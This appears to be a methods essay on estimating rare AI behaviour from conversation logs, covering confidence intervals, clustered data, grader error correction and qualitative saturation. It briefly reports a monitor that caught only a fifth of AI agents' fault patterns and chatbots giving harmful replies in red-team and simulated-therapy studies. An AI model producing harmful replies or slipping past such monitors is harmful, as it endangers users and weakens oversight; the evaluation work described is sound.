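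The shortfall of 2.5 points understates the problem for rare behaviour, because only about one in a hundred of those true rates would have been below 1%. For a true rate of 1% and a sample of 100, direct calculation gives the normal interval only a 63% chance of containing the true rate, mainly because 37% of such samples contain no cases.

There are three common replacements:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. Writing *q* for the observed share, its ends are (*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*).
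- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more cases would have a 2.5% chance of appearing, and its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over possible rates and updates it on the data. With a uniform prior, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the interval is its middle 95%.

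For three cases in 1,000 conversations, they give the following results:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.11% to 0.87% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson is usually wider than necessary. This is good advice for common behaviour, but in the harder case above, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true rate of 1% about 92% of the time, compared with about 98% for Clopper–Pearson. Only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% at every rate, which seems to justify a somewhat wider interval if the behaviour could hurt someone. The Bayesian interval's uniform prior also noticeably affects results from small counts, because it is equivalent to adding one case and one non-case to the data. With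 three cases in 1,000, it raises the average estimate from 0.3% to 0.4%.

### Several conversations from one user

These estimates assume that conversations are independent. Logged conversations seldom are, because users return with the same problem, describe it in the same way and get similar replies. Ten conversations from one user therefore contain less information about the assistant's general behaviour than ten from different users.

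Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect, which Kish introduced in 1965. It is the variance of the estimate under the actual sampling scheme divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts grouped by author, which is much the same situation. If every user contributes *m* conversations,

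design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. It is 0 if conversations from one user are no more alike than conversations from strangers, and 1 if each user always gets the same behaviour.

With ten conversations per user and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. A sample of 1,000 conversations is about as precise as 526 independent ones, and its interval should be √1.9, or 1.38, times as wide as if all 1,000 were independent. Matching the precision of 385 independent conversations would take 732. Even a very small correlation matters when each user contributes many conversations. At a *ρ* of 0.04, 1,000 conversations from ten users are equivalent to about 200 independent ones.

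Most published values come from tests of reading, mathematics and coding. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for shared passages in a reading test tripled the standard error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, obtained a *ρ* of 0.74 for maths problems written from the same template, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Across repeated draws of 100 maths problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. These correlations vary too widely to be much help in guessing how similar one lonely person's conversations are to each other. A researcher would have to estimate that from a pilot sample with several conversations from each of many users.

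The number of users also matters because a common way of handling groups works poorly when there are few of them. The method resamples whole groups from the data to see how much the estimate moves. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Two repositories give almost no information about how much repositories differ. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with *ρ* taken from earlier data, raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the maths problems. A researcher with a thousand conversations from five people likewise needs other data to estimate how much people vary.

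Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against putting the 526 into a Clopper–Pearson calculation because the method is defined for a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model is the better choice, since it gives each user their own rate and estimates how much those rates vary. In a second simulation with grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian version of this model had the right coverage at every sample size.

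Filtering for unique users, as Anthropic did in its study of personal guidance, avoids the problem but gives a rate for the average user.

### When two people supply most of the data

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion app, covering up to 120 days per person. Two of these people account for 73% of the messages, and the number of messages per person ranges from 115 to 12,627.

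When people contribute such different amounts, the *m* in the design effect has to be an average weighted by contribution (the sum of the squared contributions divided by their total), because a message picked at random usually belongs to a heavy user. Here that average is about 8,300 messages, while the plain average is about 2,700. If *ρ* were 0.1, the whole collection would tell us as much about how the companion behaves towards people in general as about 33 independent messages would, though it is still excellent for studying those ten relationships.

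Because messages are concentrated among a few users, we must also choose between two averages. A pooled average counts every message equally, while a per-person average computes a rate for each person and then averages those rates. Suppose the companion did something in 10% of the two heaviest users' messages and in 1% of everyone else's. The pooled rate would be about 7.6% and the per-person rate 2.8%. Both would be accurate, but the pooled rate would describe the typical message and the per-person rate the typical person.

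In one experiment, Behnam and colleagues took 120 messages that didn't refer to anything earlier and had a separate test model, not the companion itself, reply to them with the three preceding messages as context. They counted the replies that brought up a detail from the past anyway. The pooled rate was 46.7% and the per-person rate was 36.1%.

The gap is weak evidence that the test model did this more with heavy users, because most of it comes from two of the ten people, who supplied only three of the 120 messages between them and happened to score zero. Leaving them out raises the per-person average to 45%. A per-person average gives somebody with one message as much weight as somebody with forty, so it can be very noisy when some people supply very few messages. Setting a minimum number of messages per person helps, but the average then excludes the lightest users.

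### New contexts or repeated replies

When the researcher can have the model reply to a context again, as with written prompts or replayed conversations, there are two ways to enlarge the sample. One is to add contexts and the other is to draw more replies to the contexts already there. With *n* contexts and *k* replies to each (*k* no longer being the number of cases), the variance of the estimated rate is

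between/*n* + within/(*nk*)

The earlier split of *P*(1 − *P*) has a "between" part, due to context, and a "within" part, due to random sampling. More replies reduce only the "within" term.

Suppose the between-context variance is 0.04 and the within-context variance is 0.12, which corresponds to an overall rate of 20%. A thousand contexts answered once each give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while a hundred contexts answered ten times each give 2.3 points. Even unlimited replies to those hundred contexts would leave the standard error at 2.0 points. The design effect, with contexts in place of users, gives the same result for the hundred contexts answered ten times. *ρ* is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, so the design effect is 3.25 and the thousand replies give about the same precision as 308 independent replies.

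That value of *ρ* is realistic for at least one behaviour. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 replies to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation between replies to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 replies estimate a rate only as precisely as 407 independent replies would.

Repetition helps even less if the model nearly always does the same thing in a given context. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, compared with 50% in the invented case. Social replies probably vary more than these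 results, because the models ran at a low temperature and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Even so, one reply per context is the best use of a fixed number of replies.

The calculation changes if contexts are expensive, for instance because somebody has to obtain consent for every real conversation and anonymise it. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of replies per context as

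*k* = √((within × cost of a context)/(between × cost of a reply))

If preparing a context costs twelve times as much as generating and grading a reply, the best choice in the invented case is six replies per context. This gives about half the variance of one reply per context for the same money. Estimating the two parts of the variance also requires a few repeats, and Zhou and colleagues consider two or three runs enough for this.

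Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove the within-context part of the variance, because this changes the behaviour under study. An assistant with a 5% chance of taking the user's side in every context might never do so at a temperature of zero, where it always produces the most likely next token.

Researchers who sample the same context more than once also need to specify whether they are reporting a rate per context or per reply. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was worse than a standard refusal, which is 1.2% of prompts. The rate per reply is more relevant, because users receive individual replies, but the published figures don't determine it. It could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad reply,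 to 1.2%, if all five replies to each were bad.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Hardly anyone will read 96,000 conversations, so estimates of rare behaviour usually depend on a grader. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other conversations it flags by mistake.

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and a grader detects it with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In 100,000 conversations there are about 100 real cases, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the remaining 99,900 conversations. Only 15% of its flags are therefore correct, and the flagged share is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. The normal interval around that share, 0.54% to 0.64%, is narrow but far from the true rate of 0.1%.

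If the two error rates are known, the bias can be removed. Writing *F* for the flagged share, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the grader flags

*F* = *sP* + *f*(1 − *P*)

of all conversations, and solving for the true prevalence gives

*P* = (*F* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. In the example, the correction gives (0.5895% − 0.5%)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.1%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a strategy for choosing the hand-labelled examples used to estimate *s* and *f*.

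For rare behaviour, the correction is accurate only if the estimate of the false-positive rate is accurate. If the researcher believes that *f* is 0.4% when it is really 0.5%, the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, about double the true value of 0.1%. If they believe it is 0.6%, the result is negative. A similar error in the sensitivity has little effect. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

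Measuring the false-positive rate *f* precisely enough takes many hand-labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments make similar points. Its false-positive rate is based on 94 pairs that were not similar, of which the grader got three wrong, giving a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.7% to 9%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its final intervals, and that may be good enough for a common feature, but the estimate would be far too imprecise for a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.1%. By the sample-size formula, estimating a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 hand-labelled negatives, and the estimated prevalence could still be off by half.

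Reading every conversation the grader flags takes much less work. In the example, it flags about 590, of which about 90 are real cases. Reading them removes the false positives without requiring an estimate of their rate, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 cases in 100,000.

This still requires knowing the grader's sensitivity, which is hard to measure on real traffic. The grader missed about ten cases among more than 99,000 unflagged conversations, so reading a thousand of those conversations would probably turn up none. Researchers can test the grader on transcripts staged to show the behaviour, but staged cases may be more blatant than natural ones and make the grader look more sensitive than it is.

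A grader with low sensitivity can make a behaviour look rare even when it is common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a grader that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. If a grader catches a fifth of real cases and raises no false alarms, a flagged share of 1% means a true rate of 5%. The paper presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations, because its sensitivity is a share of fault patterns, while the flagged share is a share of turns. To correct a rate properly, the grader's error rates must be measured on the same unit as the prevalence.

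Running the same grader several times and taking a vote doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misclassifies an item tends to repeat the error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), variation between items, prompt wordings and repeated runs averages out as a researcher collects more of each, but the effect of choosing one grading model or scoring method remains until someone tries others.

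Another method works for common behaviour and needs no separate error rates. A researcher labels a random subset by hand, then adjusts the rate found there by the difference between the grader's flagged share in the full sample and in the subset. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses a version called PPI++, which chooses the size of the adjustment to reduce the variance. If the behaviour occurs in only one conversation in 1,000, though, a hand-labelled subset of 2,000 would contain about two cases, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

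The same paper points out that reusing a grader's measured error rates for a different model assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both models. This assumption is risky when the behaviour is rare. If a new model writes more warmly, and its warmth raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the old correction will make the behaviour appear roughly twice as common, even though only the tone has changed.

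## Saturation in qualitative research

A sample-size formula doesn't help a researcher who is still compiling the codebook, because they can't supply a prevalence for types of behaviour that nobody has named yet. Qualitative researchers, who often work from long interviews, have had the same difficulty for decades. Many of them continue until further interviews add nothing new, and call that point saturation. They use it to support an inventory, or an account of what the items on it mean to people, but it doesn't show how often each item occurs.

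### Theoretical saturation

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced saturation in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). In grounded theory, a researcher builds a theory from observations instead of testing an existing one. The researcher sorts what people say into categories and works out the properties of each. A category is saturated when further data no longer help develop its properties.

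Suppose a researcher interviews people about how they made up with a friend after a quarrel, and "apology" becomes one of her categories. Its properties might include who apologises first and whether they do it in words. If everyone so far has apologised by text message, she might next look for flatmates, who can't avoid each other, or for people who never apologised and are friends again anyway, rather than for more people like those she has interviewed. This is called theoretical sampling because the emerging theory determines which cases she looks for next. Guest, Bunce and Johnson explain in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006) that grounded theorists search for extreme variations of each concept until they find no more. The researcher then moves on to groups that can tell her about her other categories.

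Saturation of this kind is fairly strong evidence, because the researcher has sought out the cases most likely to contradict her theory. She can't know the sample size in advance, because she chooses each new case using categories that don't exist when she starts. The term may still overstate how complete her understanding is. Ian Dey, writing about grounded theory in 1999, called saturation an "unfortunate metaphor" for this reason and proposed "theoretical sufficiency" instead.

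### Code saturation and meaning saturation

Most qualitative studies don't build theories in this way, and outside grounded theory the term has taken on a simpler meaning. Guest and colleagues define data saturation as the point at which new information produces little or no change to the codebook. A code is a label that an analyst attaches to a passage of an interview, such as "apologised by message". When researchers look only for new codes, data saturation is also called code saturation. They may choose their interviewees at the start and never look for cases that don't fit.

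Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) distinguished code saturation from meaning saturation, the point at which new interviews reveal nothing more about the codes already on the list. The researcher in the example might create the code "apology" in her first interview and learn only in the fifteenth that some people apologise mainly to end the conversation.

*Finding a path in a methodological jungle*, a study of resilience in people living with a disease, reports code saturation after 13 interviews and meaning saturation after 17. Its most varied category was "adapting to the disease", which for some participants meant managing everything by themselves and for others meant using the support around them. Because the same code covered these nearly opposite ways of coping, an analyst who only counted new codes would have mistaken the later interviews for repetition.

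### The interview experiments

For a long time, researchers had plenty of advice about how many interviews to conduct but hardly any evidence for it. Guest, Bunce and Johnson searched 24 textbooks and seven databases and found seven sources that gave specific numbers. Five of these sources offered no evidence for their recommendations, which ranged from five to sixty interviews for most kinds of study.

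They therefore tracked how the codebook grew in their own study of 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, half in Accra, Ghana, and half in Ibadan, Nigeria. Fieldworkers recruited the women through sex work. The interviewers asked how women talk about sex and how honestly they would report their sexual behaviour to researchers. Everyone answered the same open questions in the same order, with follow-up questions where an answer seemed important. Two analysts developed the codebook, and the team recorded its state after every six interviews.

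| Interviews | Country | New codes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ghana | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 | Ghana | 20 | 100 |
| 13–18 | Ghana | 5 | 105 |
| 19–24 | Ghana | 2 | 107 |
| 25–30 | Ghana | 2 | 109 |
| 31–60 | Nigeria | 5 | 114 |

The first twelve interviews produced 92% of the codes from Ghana, and Guest and colleagues concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by then. The same twelve interviews produced 88% of the codes from both countries combined. The percentage fell because the denominator is the number of codes found by the end of the study, which was larger with both countries included. That number leaves out any code that none of the 60 women mentioned, so every study reaches 100% by its last interview.

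By the twelfth interview, 35 of the 36 codes that the analysts ended up using most often had appeared. Of the 14 codes that first appeared later, 13 were of medium or low frequency. The experiment is good evidence that a dozen interviews reveal the common themes in a group like this one, but much weaker evidence that they reveal the rare ones.

The Nigerian interviews tested whether the codebook would work elsewhere. Only one of the five codes they added was new in substance. Two others were variants of existing codes for women on a university campus, who typically don't call themselves sex workers or their partners clients. A subgroup with different habits can evidently bring new codes late in a study, though few new codes appeared here.

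Guest and colleagues noted that their participants were relatively homogeneous and their aims fairly narrow. They didn't expect the result to hold for unstructured interviews, in which new questions keep producing new answers, and they warned against using it to justify "quick and dirty" research. The figure of twelve also depends partly on the study's design, because a team that checks its codebook after every six interviews can only locate saturation at a multiple of six.

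Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi compared code saturation with meaning saturation in 25 interviews about what influences whether patients stay in HIV care. They reached code saturation after nine interviews, which yielded 91% of the codes. Braun and Clarke report in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, their critique of saturation, that the first interview alone contributed 53%. Frequent, concrete codes also reached meaning saturation within nine interviews. Rare, abstract codes took 16 to 24 interviews or didn't reach it at all. Explaining a type of conduct is therefore likely to take about twice as many interviews as only listing it, and even that may not be enough.

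### How far the experiments agree

By 2020 there were enough such experiments for a systematic review. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, identified 23 articles, 17 of which tested saturation on actual data. Across 16 sets of interviews, excluding a few outliers, saturation took 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. For focus groups it took four to eight groups.

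The low outlier, a study of medical students' attitudes, reached saturation at five interviews because it sought only broad categories. The high outlier, a study of water problems in four countries, needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the overarching themes the countries shared, though 16 or fewer were enough to find the common themes within any one country.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the studies were so alike. Of the 22 interview and focus-group data sets, 18 came from homogeneous groups, such as patients with one disease, and nearly all the research concerned health. Three interview data sets from more varied groups reached saturation at 9, 16 and 16 interviews, but three cases are too few to show a pattern. When a study reported several levels of saturation, Hennink and Kaiser compared the one closest to 90%, so much of the agreement is about when researchers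 have found 90% of the codes they will find by the end.

The last tenth of the codes can take much longer to appear. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* examined five studies with between 30 and 70 interviews and between 200 and 657 codes. Ninety per cent of the codes had appeared by interview 15 to 23, depending on the study. The last new code appeared in the final interview of one study and within three interviews of the end in the others. In the largest study, 90% of the codes had appeared by interview 23 of 70, and all of them by interview 67. A seventy-first interview might well have added another.

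The other six articles in the review use statistical models to estimate a sample size. In one by Fugard and Potts, a researcher specifies how common the rarest theme of interest is and how many times it should appear. If 10% of people hold a theme, the researcher needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice. Hennink and Kaiser reject such formulas for qualitative work because they assume random samples and known prevalences, and interviewers usually have neither. This objection is fair for purposive interviews but weaker for conversations drawn at random from a log, where a researcher who doesn't know how common a type of conversation is can still calculate the sample size needed if its prevalence were, say, 1%.

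### Claims without evidence

The experiments came with many caveats, but other researchers have often treated twelve as a general minimum. Braun and Clarke describe a study of online health videos that checked for saturation after the eighth and twelfth videos and cited the 2006 experiment for the minimum. They also found a paper that cites their own book as recommending at least twelve interviews, though they make no such recommendation in it.

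In *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues reviewed 214 interview studies published in three health journals between 2003 and 2017. Only 60 gave any reason for their sample size, and saturation accounted for 46 of the 83 reasons given. Some of the articles cited other literature in support, but none demonstrated saturation with evidence from its own interviews.

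Some of the reasons were rather weak. In one article, the researchers considered 13 interviews sufficient because earlier publications had recommended at least 12 for saturation. In another, the researchers planned to continue until saturation but ran out of volunteers, then cited repetition in the last few interviews. The repetition may have been real, but readers can't judge it without knowing what was still new in those interviews.

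One study in the *British Medical Journal* followed a better practice. The researchers found no new topics after about two thirds of the interviews, but coded the rest anyway to learn how typical each view was and to collect unusual cases. They could then report what happened after the point where many would have stopped.

### Base size, run length and threshold

Janice Morse, a methodologist who regards saturation as essential to good qualitative work, complained in 1995 that it was "evident mainly by declaration". Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a calculation that researchers can carry out while they collect data and then publish. It has four steps:

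1. Count the different codes in the first few interviews. The number of interviews is the base size, usually four, five or six, and the count of codes serves as a fixed denominator.
2. Count the codes that appear for the first time in the next two or three interviews. The number of interviews in this group is the run length.
3. Divide the new codes in the run by the codes in the base. Stop if the result is at or below a chosen threshold, either 5% or zero.
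4. Otherwise conduct one more interview, drop the earliest interview from the run and calculate again.

Suppose the researcher studying quarrels between friends chooses a base size of four, a run length of two and a threshold of 5%. Her first four interviews give 25 codes.

| Interview | New codes | New codes in the run | Share of the 25 base codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | | |
| 2 | 7 | | |
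| 3 | 4 | | |
| 4 | 2 | | |
| 5 | 3 | | |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 16% |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 12% |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 8% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4% |

She stops after the ninth interview and reports saturation at 7+2, meaning seven interviews plus two more to confirm that little was new. Her codebook contains 32 codes.

Suppose she had continued, and the tenth and eleventh interviews added no new codes. With a threshold of zero, she would have stopped after the eleventh. If a twelfth person had described making up with a dying friend and added two codes, the share for the latest run would have risen to 8%, above her threshold. How often a run without new codes misleads in this way depends on how rare the missing codes are, which she can't tell from the table.

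Guest and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their thresholds doesn't guarantee saturation. They compare the thresholds to the cut-offs for *p*-values, which are also set by convention. This comparison makes the method seem somewhat more rigorous than it is, because the thresholds, unlike *p*-value cut-offs, have no defined error probability.

They also argue that a ratio makes the result depend less on how finely an analyst divides the codes, because finer codes enlarge both the numerator and the denominator. This is true when the base contains many codes. When it contains fewer than 20, a single new code exceeds 5%, so the two thresholds are equivalent. An analyst with 15 broad codes must wait for a run with no new codes, while one with 100 narrow codes may stop with five new codes in the latest run.

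The method's main advantage is that readers can check it. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of student placements in Australian aged-care homes, applied it retrospectively and published the counts. The first interview with a family carer gave 22 new codes and the fifth gave none. Readers who consider five carers too few can still see what the decision was based on.

### What the rule leaves unfound

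Guest and colleagues tested the method on three existing sets of interviews with complete codebooks. In one, 40 African American men discussed how they seek health care. In another, 48 mothers in the south-eastern United States discussed medical risk and research in pregnancy. The third set, with 60 women at higher risk of HIV in Kenya and South Africa, was the most varied.

They generated 10,000 artificial studies from each set by drawing interviews in random order, with replacement. For each study, they recorded where the method would have stopped and the share of the full codebook found by then. The table gives the medians for a base size of four. The interview counts exclude the confirming run.

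| Threshold and run length | Men, health care | Mothers, pregnancy | Women, HIV risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, run of two | 6 interviews, 78% of codes | 6 interviews, 79% | 9 interviews, 64% |
| 5%, run of three | 7 interviews, 83% | 8 interviews, 82% | 12 interviews, 71% |
| Zero, run of two | 11 interviews, 87% | 11 interviews, 87% | 12 interviews, 69% |
| Zero, run of three | 14 interviews, 90% | 14 interviews, 89% | 16 interviews, 76% |

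Base size made almost no difference, so four interviews are probably enough for the base. A longer run and a stricter threshold both helped, but they required more interviews.

The last column is the most worrying. With a threshold of zero and a run of three, the typical study of the more varied group stopped only two interviews later than the others, but it had missed about a quarter of the codes, compared with a tenth for the others. A researcher would have had no warning mid-study, because three interviews without a new code look the same in either case. Under the loosest rule, one in twenty artificial studies of this group had found 45% of the codes or fewer when they stopped.

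These figures have two biases in opposite directions. The full codebooks contain only what the original interviews revealed, so the method may have found a smaller share of everything there was to find than the figures suggest. Drawing with replacement also means that some interviews in an artificial study are copies of earlier ones, which can't contain new codes. With 40 interviews, the twelfth draw has about a one in four chance of being a copy. This probably makes the artificial studies stop a little too soon, so real studies might do somewhat better.

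### Whether there is anything to complete

All of these methods assume that the interviews contain a stock of codes that the analyst gradually uncovers. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject this assumption for reflexive thematic analysis, the approach they developed. Analysts using it may rename, split, merge or abandon codes at any time, and they construct themes from the codes as they work. A theme is a pattern of shared meaning that depends on the analyst's questions and theoretical background as well as on the transcript.

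Suppose an interviewee brought her friend a cake after they quarrelled. The analyst first codes this as a gesture of apology. Weeks later, without any new interview, she begins to see it as a way to avoid apologising, and rereads all the earlier interviews with that in mind. If meaning arises from interpretation in this way, another reading can always produce more of it, so the data can never be complete, and an analyst who reports "no new themes" is reporting that she has decided to stop looking.

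Braun and Clarke also make a more practical objection, which should probably worry applied researchers more because it applies even if codes really are there to be found. Themes in saturation studies are often little more than topics, and sometimes they come straight from the interview questions. Since everyone answers the same questions, every topic turns up almost at once and saturation is practically inevitable. The criterion for finding a theme is also arbitrary. In most of the experiments one mention is enough, but one study requires three.

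As an alternative to saturation, Braun and Clarke recommend information power (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016). The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants a study needs. Ten long, frank interviews with people who have been through the same kind of quarrel might be enough to answer a narrow question, while thirty short interviews about friendship in general would not be. Braun and Clarke suggest that researchers estimate a range beforehand, based on the breadth of the question, the diversity of the participants and the depth of data from each, and then settle on the final number during data collection by judging how rich the material is.

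This is sensible advice for planning, and it takes account of the quality of the interviews, which a count of new codes does not measure. But it gives no stopping point that someone else could check. Two researchers can disagree about whether fifteen interviews hold enough information, and the concept provides no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

Guest and colleagues had already answered a version of the main objection in 2006. They accept that anyone can find endless ways to interpret even a small set of data. They ask a narrower question, which is how few interviews give particular analysts a solid understanding when they use a particular method for a particular objective. They concede that they could find new themes in their own 60 interviews, but think this unlikely if the same people used the same techniques for the same purpose. Whether the themes are complete therefore depends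 on how the researcher reads the interviews, and the researcher has to describe that way of reading. The later method is similarly limited in scope, as it was intended for applied studies with fairly narrow questions about practical problems.

Braun and Clarke largely accept this. They say saturation can be coherent when the questions are structured, the participants are similar and the codes cover fairly obvious meanings, and that it generally suits studies with a codebook. The two sides disagree more about whether codebook studies are the best kind of qualitative research than about whether saturation suits them.

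For a codebook of behaviour types, the reply seems good enough as long as readers can apply the definitions consistently. The two readers in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study applied a coarse distinction much more consistently than fine ones. If the distinctions are too fine, an apparently new code could be a second reader's interpretation of something the first had already labelled.

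## Saturation applied to AI transcripts

Most of the interview experiments reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. Conversations with a chat model differ from interviews in several ways, most of which increase the number needed.

### How conversations differ from interviews

Saturation may take fewer transcripts than interviews, mainly because a model is more uniform than a group of people. Interviewees have different life histories, but all the conversations with one version of an assistant come from the same network and share its tendencies. If the assistant opens nearly every reply to an unhappy user with reassurance, a reader will know this after a handful of conversations. The same uniformity can also make her stop too early. After ten nearly identical conversations about quarrels between flatmates, she may wrongly conclude that she has seen how the assistant handles quarrels in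 general.

Users' requests vary far more than an interview guide allows. One user wants help with a wedding speech, and another asks whether to forgive her father. Behaviour that depends on a particular context appears only when a user brings that context. Guest and colleagues didn't expect their result to hold for unstructured interviews, and conversations with a deployed model are less structured than almost any interview.

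A conversation with an assistant also tends to contain less material than an interview. The first six interviews in Ghana produced 80 codes in total, while many conversations consist of one or two messages and their replies, which are unlikely to show more than a few types of behaviour.

Conversations with a model are cheap, so a reader can collect more of them, though this doesn't change how many she needs. She can insist on a run of fifty conversations without a new code before she stops, where an interviewer might settle for three. She can also write the message that seems most likely to contradict her codebook and send it to the model the same afternoon. Theoretical sampling, which is slow and expensive with people, is therefore fairly easy with a model.

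Saturation may not last, however. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (2026) describes an interview study on security that didn't reach saturation. The researchers who ran it argued that saturation may hold only briefly where attackers keep changing their behaviour. Similarly, an operator can change an assistant's instructions overnight, so a codebook that was complete may later have gaps.

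### Reading a hundred traces

People who build AI products already use a version of the criterion. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise developers to read at least 100 varied traces, each of which is the complete record of one user's session. The developer reads the first 30 or more without help and notes anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. A coding agent then searches the remaining traces for similar examples, and the developer accepts or rejects each one. The developer keeps reading past 100 as long as new traces reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones.

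Husain and Shankar call this stopping rule theoretical saturation. It is closer to data saturation, but it is stricter than waiting for new codes to stop, because a change to an existing type also counts. They give no evidence for the figure of 100 and don't say how many traces in a row must add nothing. However, 100 seems a sensible minimum, given how little a single session may contain.

The search for similar examples could make saturation appear too soon, because it is good at finding more cases of a known failure but poor at finding one unlike the others. If the developer finds most of the later traces through this search, those traces will add few new types for that reason alone. Reading some of the remaining traces at random would guard against this.

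The list also covers only failures. Describing how an assistant usually responds to good news requires codes for ordinary behaviour as well, and developing them will mean reading more transcripts.

Husain and Shankar treat measurement as a separate stage. For each type of failure that requires judgment, they recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples to develop and test a grader. Ideally, the development set and the final test set would each contain 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 passes. If a failure occurs in 1% of sessions, finding the 60 to 100 failures needed for both sets by random sampling would take 6,000 to 10,000 sessions. Developers will therefore usually have to search for failures instead, and the share of failures in the labelled set then can't be used to estimate their prevalence.

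The labelled examples show roughly how well the grader works, but 50 passing examples are far too few to measure its false-positive rate precisely enough for rare behaviour. So a hundred traces can be enough to start a list of failures, and another hundred or two enough to build a useful grader for one of them, without anyone knowing how often that failure occurs.

### Saturation in a study of AI psychotherapists

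A much smaller number comes from Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), who use the word "saturation" for something else. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, they tested chatbots as psychotherapists for people with alcohol use disorder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, played 15 patients, who represented five clinical profiles at three stages of readiness to change. The researchers ran the more common profiles more often, which gave 30 pairings for each of six conditions:

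- ChatGPT with almost no instructions
- ChatGPT with instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling method
- Gemini with the same instructions
- the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters
- a chatbot with instructions to be harmful
- an educational booklet, which the patients read in instalments

Each pairing was supposed to last four weekly sessions. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide in the simulated weeks between sessions.

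To check whether 30 pairings were enough, Steenstra and colleagues adapted saturation from qualitative research. They applied the following procedure separately to each outcome they measured, such as the patient's trust in the therapist or the number of crises:

1. Draw 1,000 artificial samples of every size from 1 to 30, with replacement, from the results.
2. Calculate the width of the 95% confidence interval at each size.
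3. Fit a curve that levels off to these widths.
4. Call the measure saturated at the size where the width has fallen by 95% of the total fall that the curve predicts. A measure that varies hardly or not at all also counts as saturated.

On average, a measure reached saturation after 9.68 pairings. The slowest took 22.9, so Steenstra and colleagues concluded that 30 were enough. The fastest measures took one pairing, typically because the event they measured never occurred.

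This criterion depends on how precise the researchers' pre-chosen measures are, not on whether new codes have stopped appearing. A new kind of harmful reply would not delay saturation, because the procedure cannot add it to the list.

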